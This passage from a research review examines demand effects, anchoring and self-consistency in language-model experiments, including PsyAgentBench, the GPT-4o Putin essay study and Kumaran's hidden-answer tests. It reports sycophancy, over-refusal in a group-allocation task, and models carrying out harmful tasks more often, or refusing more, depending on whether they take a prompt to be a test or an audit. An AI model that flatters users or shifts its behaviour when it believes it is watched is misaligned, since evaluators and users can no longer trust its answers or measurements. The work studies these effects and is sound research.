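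The disposition to comply could come from two kinds of training. Developers train models to follow instructions, and a model may treat an implied expectation much like a weak instruction. Developers also use preference training, usually by having people compare two replies and rewarding the model for the kind they prefer. If people tend to prefer replies that agree with them, this rewards agreement. Early research on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, traced it to preference training, and Bose cites that explanation.

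More recent work by Atwell and colleagues and by Shapira and colleagues, discussed above, separates flattery from the reasonable use of a user's opinion as evidence. Sycophancy also varies between current models from one developer, as Shapira's tests of Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 show. It is only one source of demand effects. If a user insists on a wrong answer in what is plainly a test of whether the model will resist, deferring to the user and meeting the test's expectation would require opposite replies.

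Models that recognise a test are a more direct parallel to Orne's volunteers. According to Bose's summary of research, reasoning models refuse more requests when they take the situation to be an audit and comply more when they take it to be a hypothetical exercise. Models carried out harmful tasks up to twice as often when they recognised the prompt as unreal. The direction of a demand effect therefore depends on what kind of test the model takes the situation to be.

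Language models are usually able to give the answer a prompt seems to expect. In Szeider's experiment, a model only has to write a lower number to produce the expected result. The earlier rating and the supposed remedy are in the same conversation, so the model doesn't need information about what other groups are reading, as Mummolo and Peterson's respondents did.

### Naming the experiment

Bose built PsyAgentBench, a set of classic psychology experiments for language models, to find out which effects depend on telling the model what the experiment is. In the named version, the system prompt identifies the experiment, for example as a replication of the Asch conformity experiment. The blind version presents the same task as routine and contains no psychological vocabulary.

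Each experiment also has a textbook form and a form with invented content. In the invented form of Asch's experiment, the model matches strings of made-up symbols instead of comparing lines. The model has either no persona or one of two one-sentence personas. The agreeable persona is warm, cooperative and values group harmony highly, while the disagreeable one is sceptical, independent-minded and comfortable disagreeing with others. This gives twelve versions of every experiment, each with 8 to 12 items and 20 repetitions.

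The released data contain 41,904 trials from seven experiments. Bose left two of these experiments out of the main results because they did not work as tests of a model. In one, on returning favours, the persona in effect acted as an instruction. The agreeable persona always agreed to a costly request and the disagreeable one almost never did, whether or not the other party had done it a favour first.

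The table shows the results for gpt-oss-120B without a persona. In the framing experiment, the model chooses between a certain outcome and a gamble, described as either gains or losses. The framing effect is the difference in how often it chooses the certain outcome under the two descriptions. The sunk cost effect is how much more often the model continues a failing project when it has already invested in it. In the last experiment, the model divides points between members of two arbitrary groups.

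| Experiment and measure | Textbook, blind | Textbook, named | Invented, blind | Invented, named | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asch: follows the wrong majority | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 39.2% | about 37% |
| Anchoring: median anchoring index | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.01 | about 0.49 |
| Framing: difference in certain choices | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.79 | about 0.50 |
| Sunk cost: difference in continuing | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | about 0.35 |
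| Arbitrary groups: refuses the task | 14.4% | 23.8% | 19.4% | 10.0% | – |

The Asch result looks most like a demand effect, since the model gives the group's answer after stating the correct one. It also conforms more than twice as often as people do. A model reproducing the published figure should have conformed in about a third of trials, so its behaviour fits the popular lesson of the experiment better than the actual data.

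The name alone had no effect on the two Llama models. With the agreeable persona added, Llama-3.3-70B conformed in 46 percent of trials with lines but only 4 percent with symbols. For gpt-oss-120B, the figures were 97 and 86 percent. Bose takes the sharp drop in the Llama model as a sign that it was recalling the specific experiment. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Llama models had error rates of up to 10 percent on the symbol task even without a group. Also, a sentence about valuing group harmony comes close to being an instruction to conform.

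Framing also depended on the name, but the effect was larger with invented content. A model that had only memorised the textbook answer should have shown the reverse. The model tested may instead have learned the general rule that people avoid risks when they stand to gain and take them when they stand to lose, and imitated that behaviour in a new setting. But there was only one scenario of each kind, so the difference could easily come from the scenarios themselves.

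A famous name is evidently not enough to make gpt-oss-120B produce the textbook result. Sunk cost is a well-known bias, but naming the experiment had no effect. The prompts stated that the project had poor prospects and that abandoning it was more cost-effective, and the model answered accordingly.

#### Anchoring without a demand effect

The anchoring results are the clearest case of an effect that does not depend on naming the study. On general-knowledge questions, the median index was zero in all six combinations of persona and label. Even when the prompt announced a study of anchoring bias, the model gave the answer it had learned instead of moving toward the anchor, although it had followed the group in the named Asch experiment. On invented quantities, the index ranged from 0.90 to 1.01. Naming the study raised it slightly, though there was little room for an increase.

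Near-total reliance on the anchor is not necessarily a bias. When a question concerns an invented commodity, the anchor is the only information about its value, and a sensible reader might well use it. Bose gives this explanation the same weight as anchoring. Separating the two would require questions on which the model has partial knowledge, since people still rely on an anchor when they have partial knowledge, but the benchmark contains none. In 3 to 4 percent of the invented items, the model did not follow an implausibly small anchor and gave an estimate many orders of magnitude larger, so Bose reports medians.

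#### Refusals and other limits

In the experiment with arbitrary groups, gpt-oss-120B often refused to divide the points. Naming the study increased refusals when the groups were based on a supposed preference for the painters Klee or Kandinsky, and reduced them when the groups were explicitly fictional and assigned by coin flip. With either persona, refusals fell below 5 percent. Because refusal rates differed between conditions, any measure of favouritism in the remaining replies compares differently filtered samples. Bose's program at first recorded the refusals as unreadable answers because it didn't recognise the curly apostrophes in them.

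Four of the five experiments ran only on gpt-oss-120B, so the differences between them may be peculiar to that model. All runs used one provider and one sampling temperature, which controls how random the replies are. Bose also warns that an experiment's name may act as an instruction. "Asch conformity experiment" contains the word "conformity", and a model could follow that word without recognising the experiment or responding to its expected result, or the word might even work as a lexical prime.

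A useful test that Bose did not run would be to mislabel the line-judging task as a study of anchoring. If the model still follows the group, being told that the task is a psychology experiment may be enough to produce the effect, but if it stops, the particular name matters. A second label that identifies Asch's experiment without the word "conformity" could then show whether that word was responsible.

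### Instructions to ignore a cue

Researchers sometimes try to rule out demand by telling the model to disregard the suspect cue, as Szeider did with an anti-framing instruction. They argue that if the effect persists, demand cannot be the cause. This would follow if the instruction reliably removed demand and changed nothing else. But the instruction, which is meant to bring φ*E[h]* in the formula above to zero, may instead leave it unchanged, increase it or reverse its sign.

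The instruction may fail to suppress the effect. The models in Lou's study still anchored when told to ignore the anchor. People are not necessarily better at this, and Orne thought their response to demand characteristics was largely not conscious. If so, a person or a model could comply without intending to, and an instruction aimed at deliberate compliance could leave the cause unaddressed.

A counter-instruction may also repeat the cue. An instruction such as "do not let the tool's description lower your rating" explicitly states the suspected effect while telling the model to avoid it. In Mummolo and Peterson's first survey, an explicit statement of the hypothesis improved people's guesses about it far more than a hint did.

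Finally, the instruction can create a new demand in the opposite direction. Orne suspected that cues work best when they convey the purpose without being obvious. Subjects who fully know what the experimenter expects may try so hard to be honest that they distort their answers the other way. PsyAgentBench contains a similar result, although Bose did not design it for this purpose. The sentence assigning a disagreeable persona eliminated conformity in all three models, as a successful correction would, but in the named framing experiment it reversed gpt-oss-120B's effect, from 0.62 to −0.32 on the textbook scenario and from 0.79 to −0.46 on the invented one.

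An effect that disappears is equally hard to interpret. Telling a model not to lower its rating is a direct request about the answer, so the model can comply whatever caused the lower rating. The disappearance would show that the model follows the instruction, but not that the original effect came from demand.

An experimenter can learn more by encouraging both higher and lower ratings, as de Quidt and colleagues did. The experimenter could tell the model in some runs that the study expects higher ratings and in others that it expects lower ones. If the ratings hardly move, demand is an unlikely explanation for a large effect. If they swing across the whole scale, the range is too wide to show whether demand explains the effect. The method also fails if a model tends to defy such statements, so the experimenter needs to check that each one moves the ratings in the stated direction.

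Orne proposed another check, in which people who have not taken part in the experiment see all its materials and say what they think it is meant to show. This is easy to do with a model in a fresh conversation. If the model cannot guess the expected rating, it is probably not fitting its answer to that rating, at least not deliberately. A correct guess shows only that demand characteristics could explain the answer. Orne also asked people who could not be hypnotised to pretend that they were. They deceived even trained hypnotists, but this did not prove that the other subjects were pretending.

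### Blinding and its cost

Experimenters usually guard against demand effects by blinding, which means that subjects don't learn the hypothesis or what happens in the other conditions. Many researchers who use language models to simulate human participants do the same. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, argue that blinding creates a different problem in these simulations. A human shopper has a past and a budget before the experiment begins, and changing the displayed price does not alter them. A simulated shopper is defined only by the prompt, so the model has to fill in whatever the prompt leaves out, and it may do so differently when the price changes.

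One experiment simulated purchases of 40 grocery products at eleven prices, from zero to twice the regular price. When GPT-4o mini filled in missing details, it assumed at higher prices that the shopper had paid more last time and that competing products cost more too. This is a reasonable inference about real shops, but it ruins an experiment that is supposed to change only the price. In a survey of about 1,000 people, purchases fell as prices rose, but the simulated purchases first rose and then fell.

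In the notation of causal inference, the researchers wanted *P*(purchase | do(price)), the probability of a purchase when someone sets the price. The blinded prompt could equally well be read as asking for *P*(purchase | price), the probability when the price happens to be at that level. Better models cannot solve this on their own, because the prompt fits both questions and their answers differ.

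Adding more detail to the prompt removed one distortion but introduced another. When Gui and Toubia fixed the price of a competing product, the simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than the competitor and never otherwise. The competitor's price had become far too important, since real shoppers are less attentive.

Their remedy is to unblind the model by stating in the prompt that the price was drawn at random from a given range and that the customer doesn't know this. This reduced the error for every model they tested, by between 1 and more than 60 percent. For GPT-4o mini, the average error in the probability of a purchase fell from 0.53 to 0.40, still very large. After further training on the human survey data, its average error was 0.13 with blinded prompts in both training and testing, and 0.11 with unblinded ones.

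The two prompts also assign different roles, which makes the improvement harder to attribute. The blinded prompt tells the model that it is a customer, while the unblinded one tells it that it is an expert in predicting customers. Some of the gain could come from asking the model to predict a customer's behavior instead of acting as the customer. A prompt that gave the expert role without mentioning the random price would separate the effect of the role from the effect of mentioning the random price.

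Blinding is meant to prevent demand effects, but whether unblinding invites them depends on what the prompt reveals. Gui and Toubia disclose how the price was set but not the result they expect. PsyAgentBench's named prompts reveal the expected result, because anyone who knows the experiment also knows its result.

A study of a model's own ratings could use this difference by stating in the prompt that the researchers drew the tool's description at random from several, without indicating what ratings they expect. The description would then also be much weaker evidence about what the tool does, so any remaining shift in the ratings would be harder to defend as a reasonable use of context. However, the prompt would also disclose that the model was in an experiment. PsyAgentBench cannot show whether that disclosure alone changes answers, because its prompts either named the experiment or presented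 the task as routine.

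## Coherence maintenance: answers fitted to the model's own earlier outputs

Anchors and demand cues usually come from someone other than the model, whereas in coherence maintenance a later answer shifts to fit one the model itself gave earlier. Psychologists have studied a similar tendency in people since the 1950s, and their theories differ on whether it requires a motive to be consistent.

### Consistency in people

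In Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance, people feel uncomfortable when their behaviour conflicts with an attitude, and they can relieve the discomfort by changing the attitude. Researchers often test this by asking people to argue for something they oppose. A person who dislikes single-payer healthcare but agrees to write an essay in favour of it will often like the policy somewhat better afterwards. The shift is larger when people believe they chose to write the essay, and in some studies it appears only then. Someone whose employer demanded the essay can explain writing it by pointing to that demand.

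Bem's self-perception theory, from 1967, does not require discomfort. It holds that people infer their attitudes from what they have done. Someone who wrote an essay supporting a policy, without being forced to, may conclude that they probably like the policy more than they thought. An outsider who knew about the essay and how it came about could make the same inference. This makes Bem's theory easier to apply to a language model, since it requires only a record of past behaviour, which the model has in its context.

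In a related effect, choice-supportive bias, people who have chosen between two options credit the chosen one with more good qualities and the rejected one with more bad qualities than the facts support. *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured this bias in four models with a memory task. All four attributed more positive features to the option they had chosen. The gap, where zero means no bias, was 0.32 for GPT-4o mini, 0.12 for GPT-4o, 0.07 for Qwen3-235B and 0.06 for DeepSeek-R1.

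### Why a text predictor would agree with itself

A document usually has one author, so its later sentences tend to agree with its earlier ones. A model that learns to predict text learns this pattern too, and coherence maintenance, as the term is used here, requires nothing more. If an assistant turn says that chess is a sport, a later turn that calls it a mere hobby becomes less likely. The same applies to mistakes. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) cites a finding by Zhang and colleagues (2024) that once a model has stated something false, the text that follows often fits the error.

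A model's agreement with its earlier answer could still be anchoring, because that answer is also a word or number in the prompt. An experimenter can check by keeping the words the same and changing only who appears to have written them. If anchoring explains the agreement, the model's new answer should shift by the same amount whether the words are attributed to the model or to someone else.

Even if the shift is larger for the model's own words, the model may have no drive to be consistent. In a novel or an interview, each speaker tends to agree with themselves and often disagrees with the others. A good text predictor should assign higher probability to an assistant turn that fits the assistant's earlier turns than to one that fits the user's. This authorship effect would be evidence against simple anchoring, but a model could have learned it entirely from how speakers behave in ordinary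 text.

Evidential use of context is a less plausible explanation when a model follows its own earlier answer than when it follows another person's. Suppose a model assigns 75 percent probability to option b and then randomly samples b. The sample adds no information about the question, because the 75 percent already followed from the question alone, so the model's confidence should stay at 75 percent. An earlier answer is informative, though, when it rests on reasoning or a tool result that has since dropped out of the context.

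### Essays about Putin

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, adapted the essay experiment for GPT-4o. In their first study, from October 2024, the model wrote either an essay of about 600 words portraying Vladimir Putin as a good or bad leader, or a control essay about the normal distribution. It then rated Putin on four seven-point scales: overall leadership, impact on Russia, economic policy and vision. The prompt presented the rating as an unrelated task and included instructions to ignore the essay and use broad knowledge of Putin and the world.

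The effect was very large despite the instruction. Across 150 conversations, ratings were 3.8 standard deviations higher after positive essays than after negative ones (Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups). Effects in human experiments of this kind are far smaller.

Text prediction alone can explain this result. A positive essay in the context makes positive text about Putin more likely later on, which Lehr and colleagues call a "context window effect". They argued that such an effect should not depend on whether the model had a choice about the essay, and tested this in a second study with 900 conversations, 150 in each of six conditions.

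In the choice conditions, the prompt said the model could freely choose which type of essay to write, but that the researchers already had some essays on one side and needed more on the other. In the no-choice conditions, it said the model must write a positive or a negative essay and the researchers insisted on it. The table gives the average ratings in standard deviations above or below the overall average.

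| Essay | No choice | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Positive about Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Control | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Negative about Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The gap between the two essay groups was 1.76 when the model had no choice and 2.32 when it had one (Cohen's d of 3.23 and 4.18), so about three quarters of the gap was present without a choice. Relative to the controls, the choice wording raised ratings after positive essays by 0.29 and lowered them after negative essays by 0.27. Without that adjustment, its effect looks much larger for positive essays than for negative ones, because the choice wording also raised ratings slightly after the control essay.

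GPT-4o's answers shifted even when it had no choice, which is unusual in human studies, and Lehr and colleagues accept that a context window effect may explain this. They take the additional shift when it had a choice as evidence of something closer to human consistency. They also considered whether the model wrote better essays when it had a choice, and whether those essays then shifted its answers more. They had Claude 3.5 rate all 600 essays about Putin on four measures, including how positively the essay portrayed him and how clear the writing was. Controlling for these ratings barely changed the effect of choice. They conclude that GPT-4o has "some functional analog to the human sense of self", though they don't claim that it is conscious.

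#### Does the choice wording isolate choice?

Besides offering a choice, the choice prompt alone told the model which essay would be more useful to the researchers, which is a demand cue. In de Quidt and colleagues' experiments, people responded far more when told that they would be doing the researchers a favour than when told what the researchers expected. Saying that positive essays are needed is closer to asking for a favour than ordering one is. A model might then carry the supposed preference over to the ratings. Lehr's team foresaw part of this problem and told the model to ignore the essay, partly because it might infer their opinion of Putin from the request, but such an instruction doesn't reliably remove demand.

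Some of the wording counts against the demand explanation. The no-choice prompt named the desired side three times and more forcefully, whereas the choice prompt mentioned both sides. If the shift grew with the number of positive words in the request, or with the pressure the request applied, the shift should have been larger without a choice. A demand explanation therefore has to rely specifically on the polite statement of need, and it has to explain why a need for essays would affect the ratings.

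A more serious problem is the assumption that a context window effect cannot depend on choice. That holds only if the effect is tone carrying over from one text to the next. In ordinary writing, people who volunteer to argue for a position are more likely to hold it than people who are ordered to. A model that has learned this would give more favourable ratings after an essay presented as voluntary. It would be making the inference Bem's theory describes, but as an outside observer would, without involving a self. The experiment shows that GPT-4o's ratings reflect how the essay came about as well as its tone, but attributing this to a need for consistency requires a further inference.

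New conditions could resolve the ambiguity. Researchers could add the sentence about needing more essays to the no-choice prompt, so that both prompts contain the same demand cue. They could also write the same essays into the assistant turn under both prompts, which would remove any difference in the essays without relying on another model's ratings. To test for the outsider's inference, they could describe a human writer who did or did not have a choice and ask the model to predict that writer's rating. If the choice wording shifts these predictions as much as it shifts the model's own ratings, the model's authorship isn't needed to explain the effect.

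### Hiding the first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) manipulated the earlier answer more directly in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. Experimenters can record a language model's first answer and then delete it from the conversation, but they cannot make a human participant forget a choice.

The model first answered a question with two options, such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. The researchers recorded its answer and computed its confidence from the probabilities it gave to the two options. They then presented the question again, followed by a model turn containing either the first answer or "xx". The last user turn reported advice from another model and asked for a final answer.

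The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it, or was also replaced by "xx", which Kumaran and colleagues call neutral advice. Its stated accuracy ranged from 50 to 100 percent in steps of ten. Two ways of displaying the first answer, three types of advice and six levels of accuracy made 36 conditions. Gemma 3 12B, the main model, answered 2,000 questions in each. The advising model did not exist, so the experimenters controlled everything it supposedly said.

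Averaged across types of advice, Gemma changed its answer in 13.1 percent of trials when its first answer was visible and in 32.5 percent when it was hidden. It changed a visible answer only after opposing advice, in 39.2 percent of those trials, compared with 85.0 percent when the answer was hidden. The averages imply that Gemma also changed a hidden answer in roughly 12 percent of trials with neutral advice.

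Some of these changes are due to chance, because the model samples its answers and will sometimes pick the less likely option on a second attempt. The confidence measure doesn't have this problem. The model's confidence in its first choice was 21 percentage points higher when that answer was visible than when it was hidden. When the advice was neutral, nothing in the prompt justified any increase. In those trials, the model's confidence was about 21 points above the Bayesian value when the answer was visible and almost exactly equal to it when the answer was hidden.

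#### Copying, anchoring and authorship

Three further experiments tested simpler explanations. In the first, Gemma had to pick the even number from a pair, and the researchers sometimes replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the planted wrong answer in 74.5 percent of trials but its own correct answer in only 8.8 percent, so it wasn't just copying the earlier turn. It still kept the planted answer about a quarter of the time, on a task it could otherwise do perfectly.

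Another possibility is that models give more weight to text in the prompt than to facts they learned in training. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues put the names and latitudes of 400 invented cities in the prompt, so that the facts and the first answer were both in the context. In the third experiment, they told the model that another model of similar size had given the first answer. The table shows how often the model changed the first answer, averaged over the types of advice.

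| Version | First answer visible | First answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Own answer, real cities | 13.1% | 32.5% |
| Own answer, invented cities | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Answer attributed to another model | 33.2% | 31.3% |

The effect persisted with invented cities but disappeared when the answer was attributed to another model. Showing the model its own answer reduced the rate of changed answers by 19.4 percentage points. Showing it an answer attributed to another model increased the rate by 1.9 points, but this increase was not significant. The interaction between visibility and attribution is therefore about 21 points.

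This result is hard to explain by anchoring, because the mere presence of an "a" or "b" should have pulled the final answer toward itself in both versions. If the model were using the context as evidence, we would expect the opposite of the observed pattern. The answer attributed to another model should have had more influence, since it might add a little information and the model's own earlier answer adds none.

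#### What else changed between the versions

The two versions differ in more than who gave the original answer. The original user turn tells the model that it can change "your original answer". The other version tells the model that it can change LLM 1's original answer, and adds that the accuracy of that answer is unknown, which gives the model a reason to discount it. The task also becomes correcting someone else's work, which could itself suggest that the work needs correcting.

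The position of the answer may also have changed. Both versions include a statement that the answer is visible above, but Kumaran and colleagues print the full conversation only for the original. For the other version they print only the new user turn, which doesn't show whether the answer was still in a model turn. If it was, a statement by the user was enough to cancel the influence of the model's own turn. If they moved it, its role and position changed along with the attribution.

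These differences weaken the conclusion about authorship more than the conclusion about anchoring. Anchoring is supposed to occur even when the anchor is plainly irrelevant, like the number on a wheel of fortune, so a remark about unknown accuracy shouldn't eliminate it. But the remark might well make the model less willing to defer to the answer, whoever wrote it. A stricter test would describe the accuracy as unknown in both versions, put the answer in the same turn in both, and change only the words that identify its author.

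#### Resistance to change and oversensitivity to advice

Other models also changed their answers less often when those answers were visible. o1-preview, which reasons before it answers, changed its answer 18.1 percent of the time when the answer was visible and 42.6 percent when it was hidden. The average difference was 16.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 27B and 15.3 for GPT-4o. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the effect may differ in size in current ones.

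Both Gemma models and GPT-4o also gave too much weight to opposing advice. The researchers could not check this for o1-preview because they had no access to its probabilities. When Gemma 3 12B could not see its first answer, opposing advice changed its confidence by about 2.6 times as much as a Bayesian calculation would justify, while agreeing advice changed it by only 1.1 times as much. Opposing advice with a stated accuracy of 50 percent is no better than a coin toss and justifies no change. Yet the model changed its answer more often than not after such advice, unless its initial confidence was above about 77 percent.

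GPT-4o's results show how these two tendencies can interact. With neutral advice, the model changed its answer in 0.7 percent of trials when the answer was visible and in 35.2 percent when it was hidden. With opposing advice, the rates were 83.8 and 87.9 percent, so visibility made almost no difference. An experiment that always challenges the model's answer could therefore miss coherence maintenance because deference to the advice masks it.

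### Errors in the model's own turn

Tsui investigated whether models correct an error in their own turn as readily as the same error in a user's turn. In the simplest example, the question is what 1 + 1 is, and the planted answer is 3. In one condition the 3 appears in the assistant turn and the model continues from there. In the other it is part of the user's message and the model replies. The comparison gives what Tsui calls the self-correction blind spot:

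$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{p(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in assistant turn})}{p(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in user turn})}$$

Here p is the proportion of trials in which the model reaches the correct answer despite the error. A model that succeeds in 80 percent of trials when the error is the user's and 20 percent when the error is its own has a blind spot of 0.75. Dividing by the proportion for the user's error adjusts for errors that the model cannot correct wherever they appear.

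The average blind spot across 14 open-source models without written reasoning was 64.5 percent. The test included trivial questions, school mathematics problems with planted errors, and longer solutions with real errors made by other models. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4 percent, so the effect was not confined to open models.

These results resemble coherence maintenance, but a model can fail to correct an error without adjusting anything to fit it. When "The answer is 3" appears in the assistant turn, the easiest continuation is to end the turn, whereas the model must write a reply when the error comes from the user. The two conditions therefore differ in whether the model has to say more about the answer.

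One of Tsui's interventions supports this reading. Adding "Wait" after the error in the assistant turn reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent on average. The error was still in the model's own turn, so authorship alone cannot have prevented the correction. The models mostly needed a cue to continue and reconsider.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In typical datasets of example replies for training chat models, the median reply contained no words such as "wait" or "however" that can introduce a correction. In two large datasets generated by reasoning models, the median was between 30 and 170. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two datasets reduced its blind spot by 76 percent, even though almost none of the examples were about mathematics. Reasoning models had small blind spots, and sometimes negative ones, meaning they recovered from their own errors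 slightly more often than from the user's. Since o1-preview still tended to keep a visible answer, training a model to catch errors may not stop it from favouring its earlier choices.

The user's turn may also be a special case. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, Llama-3.3-70B flagged most of the errors repeated in user messages but hardly any in tool responses. The model didn't write the tool responses either, so it wasn't more critical of everything written by others. Perhaps chat training teaches models to check what users claim and to build on what tools return. Tsui likewise limits the claim to a text's conversational role, because the design cannot separate that role from the text's position.

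Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models rated the same work more favourably when it appeared in their own earlier turn, but not when they were merely told they had written it. In the experiment with city latitudes, however, attributing the answer to another model removed the bias. Both findings could hold if the model's own turn creates the bias and a user's statement about who wrote the text can cancel it. Testing this would require an experiment that independently varies whose turn the text appears in and who is named as its author, while keeping everything else the same.

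### Question order

In surveys, answering one question can change the answer to the next. In a 1997 poll, Gallup asked half the respondents whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and then whether Al Gore was. It asked the other half about Gore first. Fifty percent said Clinton was when he came first, and 57 percent when he came second. For Gore, the figures were 68 and 60 percent. Each man's rating moved toward the other's when he came second, as one would expect if people fit their second answer to their first.

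Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, examined whether a regularity in human order effects also appears in a language model. Call the questions A and B. The QQ equality states that the probability of giving different answers to the two questions is the same in both orders:

$$p_{AB}(\text{yes}, \text{no}) + p_{AB}(\text{no}, \text{yes}) = p_{BA}(\text{yes}, \text{no}) + p_{BA}(\text{no}, \text{yes})$$

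The subscripts give the order of the questions, and the answers appear in that order. The equality can hold even when order affects the answers to each question. In the Clinton and Gore poll, the ratings moved by 7 and 8 points, but the proportion of people who answered the two questions differently was 22.1 percent in one order and 22.5 percent in the other. Wang and colleagues found that the equality held closely across 72 datasets, most of them national surveys.

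Wang and Busemeyer derived the QQ ("quantum question") equality from a model that applies the mathematics of quantum measurement to judgment. In the model, answering a question changes the state that determines the next answer. The derivation assumes that nothing else changes the context between the questions. *Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements* (2015) discusses a survey about the baseball players Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson whose results violated the equality. Wang and Busemeyer attributed the violation to the background information that respondents received with each question.

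#### Simple repetition passes the test

One might hope to use the equality to identify the cause of an order effect, but Kang proves that a very simple mechanism also satisfies it. Suppose the second answer repeats the first with probability *r* and is otherwise the answer the respondent would have given without the first question. Let *a* be the probability of a yes to A when it comes first, and *b* the same for B. The two answers then differ with probability

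$$(1 - r)\,[\,a(1 - b) + (1 - a)\,b\,]$$

Swapping *a* and *b* leaves this expression unchanged, so the equality holds exactly. Repetition also produces order effects by pulling the second answer toward the first.

With *a* = 0.50 for Clinton, *b* = 0.68 for Gore and *r* = 0.4, this mechanism predicts second-place ratings of 57 percent for Clinton and 61 percent for Gore, very close to the poll's actual figures. But it also predicts that 30 percent of people will give different answers for the two politicians, compared with about 22 percent in the poll. Opinions of the two were presumably related regardless of question order. Kang writes that Wang and colleagues also rejected a repetition model for people, because the order effects in their data did not grow with the difference between the two ratings as the model requires.

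The equality can fail if repetition depends on the answer. For example, if a respondent repeats a yes more readily than a no, the disagreement rates differ between the two orders whenever *a* and *b* differ. So a violation doesn't rule out a tendency toward consistency, and a match doesn't establish one.

#### The test on a language model

Kang tested Qwen3-4B, a small model, on 18 pairs of questions, most from old surveys. Kang asked the first question in a user turn and recorded the model's probability for each answer. Then, much as Armstrong did with questions about chess, Kang wrote each of the two possible answers into the assistant turn of a separate copy of the conversation and asked the second question. Weighting each copy by the probability of its first answer gives the full distribution of answer pairs without sampling.

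Thirteen of the 18 pairs violated the equality by more than the small margin Kang had set in advance. These violations tell us little about the cause because the model's answers were so extreme. For 17 pairs, the model gave one answer a probability above 99 percent at more than half of the measured positions. Survey respondents disagree with one another, but this model mostly gave one answer with near certainty and sometimes switched to the other when the order changed. Asking it to play a survey respondent did not help much. Its answers were still nearly deterministic for seven of the eight pairs tested this way.

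The answer labels also had a large effect. The model answered the survey questions with the letter A or B, and Kang ran each pair with both assignments of letters to answers. Swapping the letters changed the verdict for 4 of 13 pairs. For another pair, it reversed which order produced much more disagreement. An experimenter who used only one assignment could easily mistake a tendency to choose or repeat a particular letter for a preference for consistent opinions.

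One pair of questions looks like a perfect case of coherence. When question A came first, the model answered yes to both with a probability of 39 percent and no to both with a probability of 61 percent. When B came first, it always answered no to both. The equality holds because the two answers never differed, but the order changed the probability of a yes by 39 percentage points for each question. The answers alone cannot show whether this is coherence maintenance, repetition of a letter, or two opinions that really do belong together.

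Kang's procedure would allow a more direct test, because it already measures the second answer after a planted yes and after a planted no. Comparing the log-odds of the second answer after each would show the first answer's influence even when the model is nearly certain. Repeating the comparison with the first answer attributed to someone else would show how much of that influence depends on the answer being attributed to the model.

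### What a fresh context removes

A new conversation removes the model's earlier answers, its actions and any reasoning the developer would have passed back. If an effect then disappears, something in the removed context must have been involved, though the experiment doesn't show which part or why. Experimenters also have to make sure that nothing else carries over. Lehr and colleagues turned off ChatGPT's memory feature, which can carry information from one chat to another. They asked each of the four questions about Putin in a separate branch so that one rating could not influence the next.

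*Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes having a model check its work in a new session, where the work appears as outside input. The proposal relies on the hypothesis that this removes the trigger for the blind spot, an effect the paper did not measure directly. Tsui's tests on errors that models had made themselves suggest that the gain may be modest. When these errors reappeared as outside input, models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them. The models probably lacked the knowledge to recognise some of the rest.

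In a fresh context, the same model starts from the same probabilities, so it will often repeat its first answer without any record of it. Agreement between separate conversations is therefore not evidence of coherence maintenance. The test is whether answers agree more when the earlier one is visible than when it isn't, as in Kumaran's experiment.

Fresh contexts can also remove information that the answer should depend on. A model that worked out an intermediate result or read a document earlier in the conversation may answer worse without it. Self-report questions also depend on the earlier conversation. Szeider asked models to rate their strain while they worked on an impossible task, and in a new conversation they would have no such strain to rate. Pasting the old transcript into a user turn would restore the information but present the work as someone else's.

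For such questions, it is better to keep the conversation and replace only the earlier rating with "xx". This removes one possible source of pressure for consistency and leaves the task in place. But the assistant turn would still contain the call to the relief tool, and the model could fit a lower rating to that call instead of to the earlier number.

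## What each explanation predicts, and how to design an ablation that tells them apart

Most single changes to a prompt cannot show which explanation is right, because two or three of the explanations predict the same result. An experimenter needs changes for which the explanations predict different results.

### Seven changes to a prompt

The table is for cases where something in a prompt has shifted an answer and one explanation accounts for the whole shift. Each cell shows how the change on the left should affect the shift. The last column lists explanations that the change cannot tell apart because they predict the same result.

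| Change | Anchoring | Demand | Coherence | Evidential use | Same prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the same words to another channel | stays | stays if the expectation is still clear | goes if the words leave the assistant turn | depends on how credible the new channel is | anchoring, demand |
| Keep the words, scramble their meaning | stays | goes | goes if the model's action took its meaning from those words | goes | demand, coherence, evidential use |
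| Keep the meaning, replace the words | goes or shrinks | stays | stays | stays | demand, coherence, evidential use |
| Reverse the stated expectation | stays | reverses | stays | stays if the statement is only a hope | anchoring, coherence, evidential use |
| Hide the model's earlier answer | goes if that answer was the anchor | stays | goes | stays | anchoring with coherence; demand with evidential use |
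| Attribute that answer to someone else | stays | stays | goes | depends on how reliable the named source is | anchoring, demand |
| Let the experimenter make the choice | stays | stays or grows | goes | stays | anchoring, demand, evidential use |

Simple anchoring predicts that moving a word or number within the prompt should have little effect on the answer. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, found a large effect. Qwen2.5-7B was given school maths problems with worked solutions whose reasoning was correct but whose last line stated a wrong answer, and it repeated the wrong answer on 59 percent of 100 problems. When the wrong answer appeared in a "Context" header before the question instead, the model repeated it on only 2 percent. Evidently, the presence of a wrong answer in the prompt was not enough to make the model repeat it. But the move changed the answer's position, label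 and apparent purpose all at once, so anchoring that depends on closeness to the reply could still explain the result.

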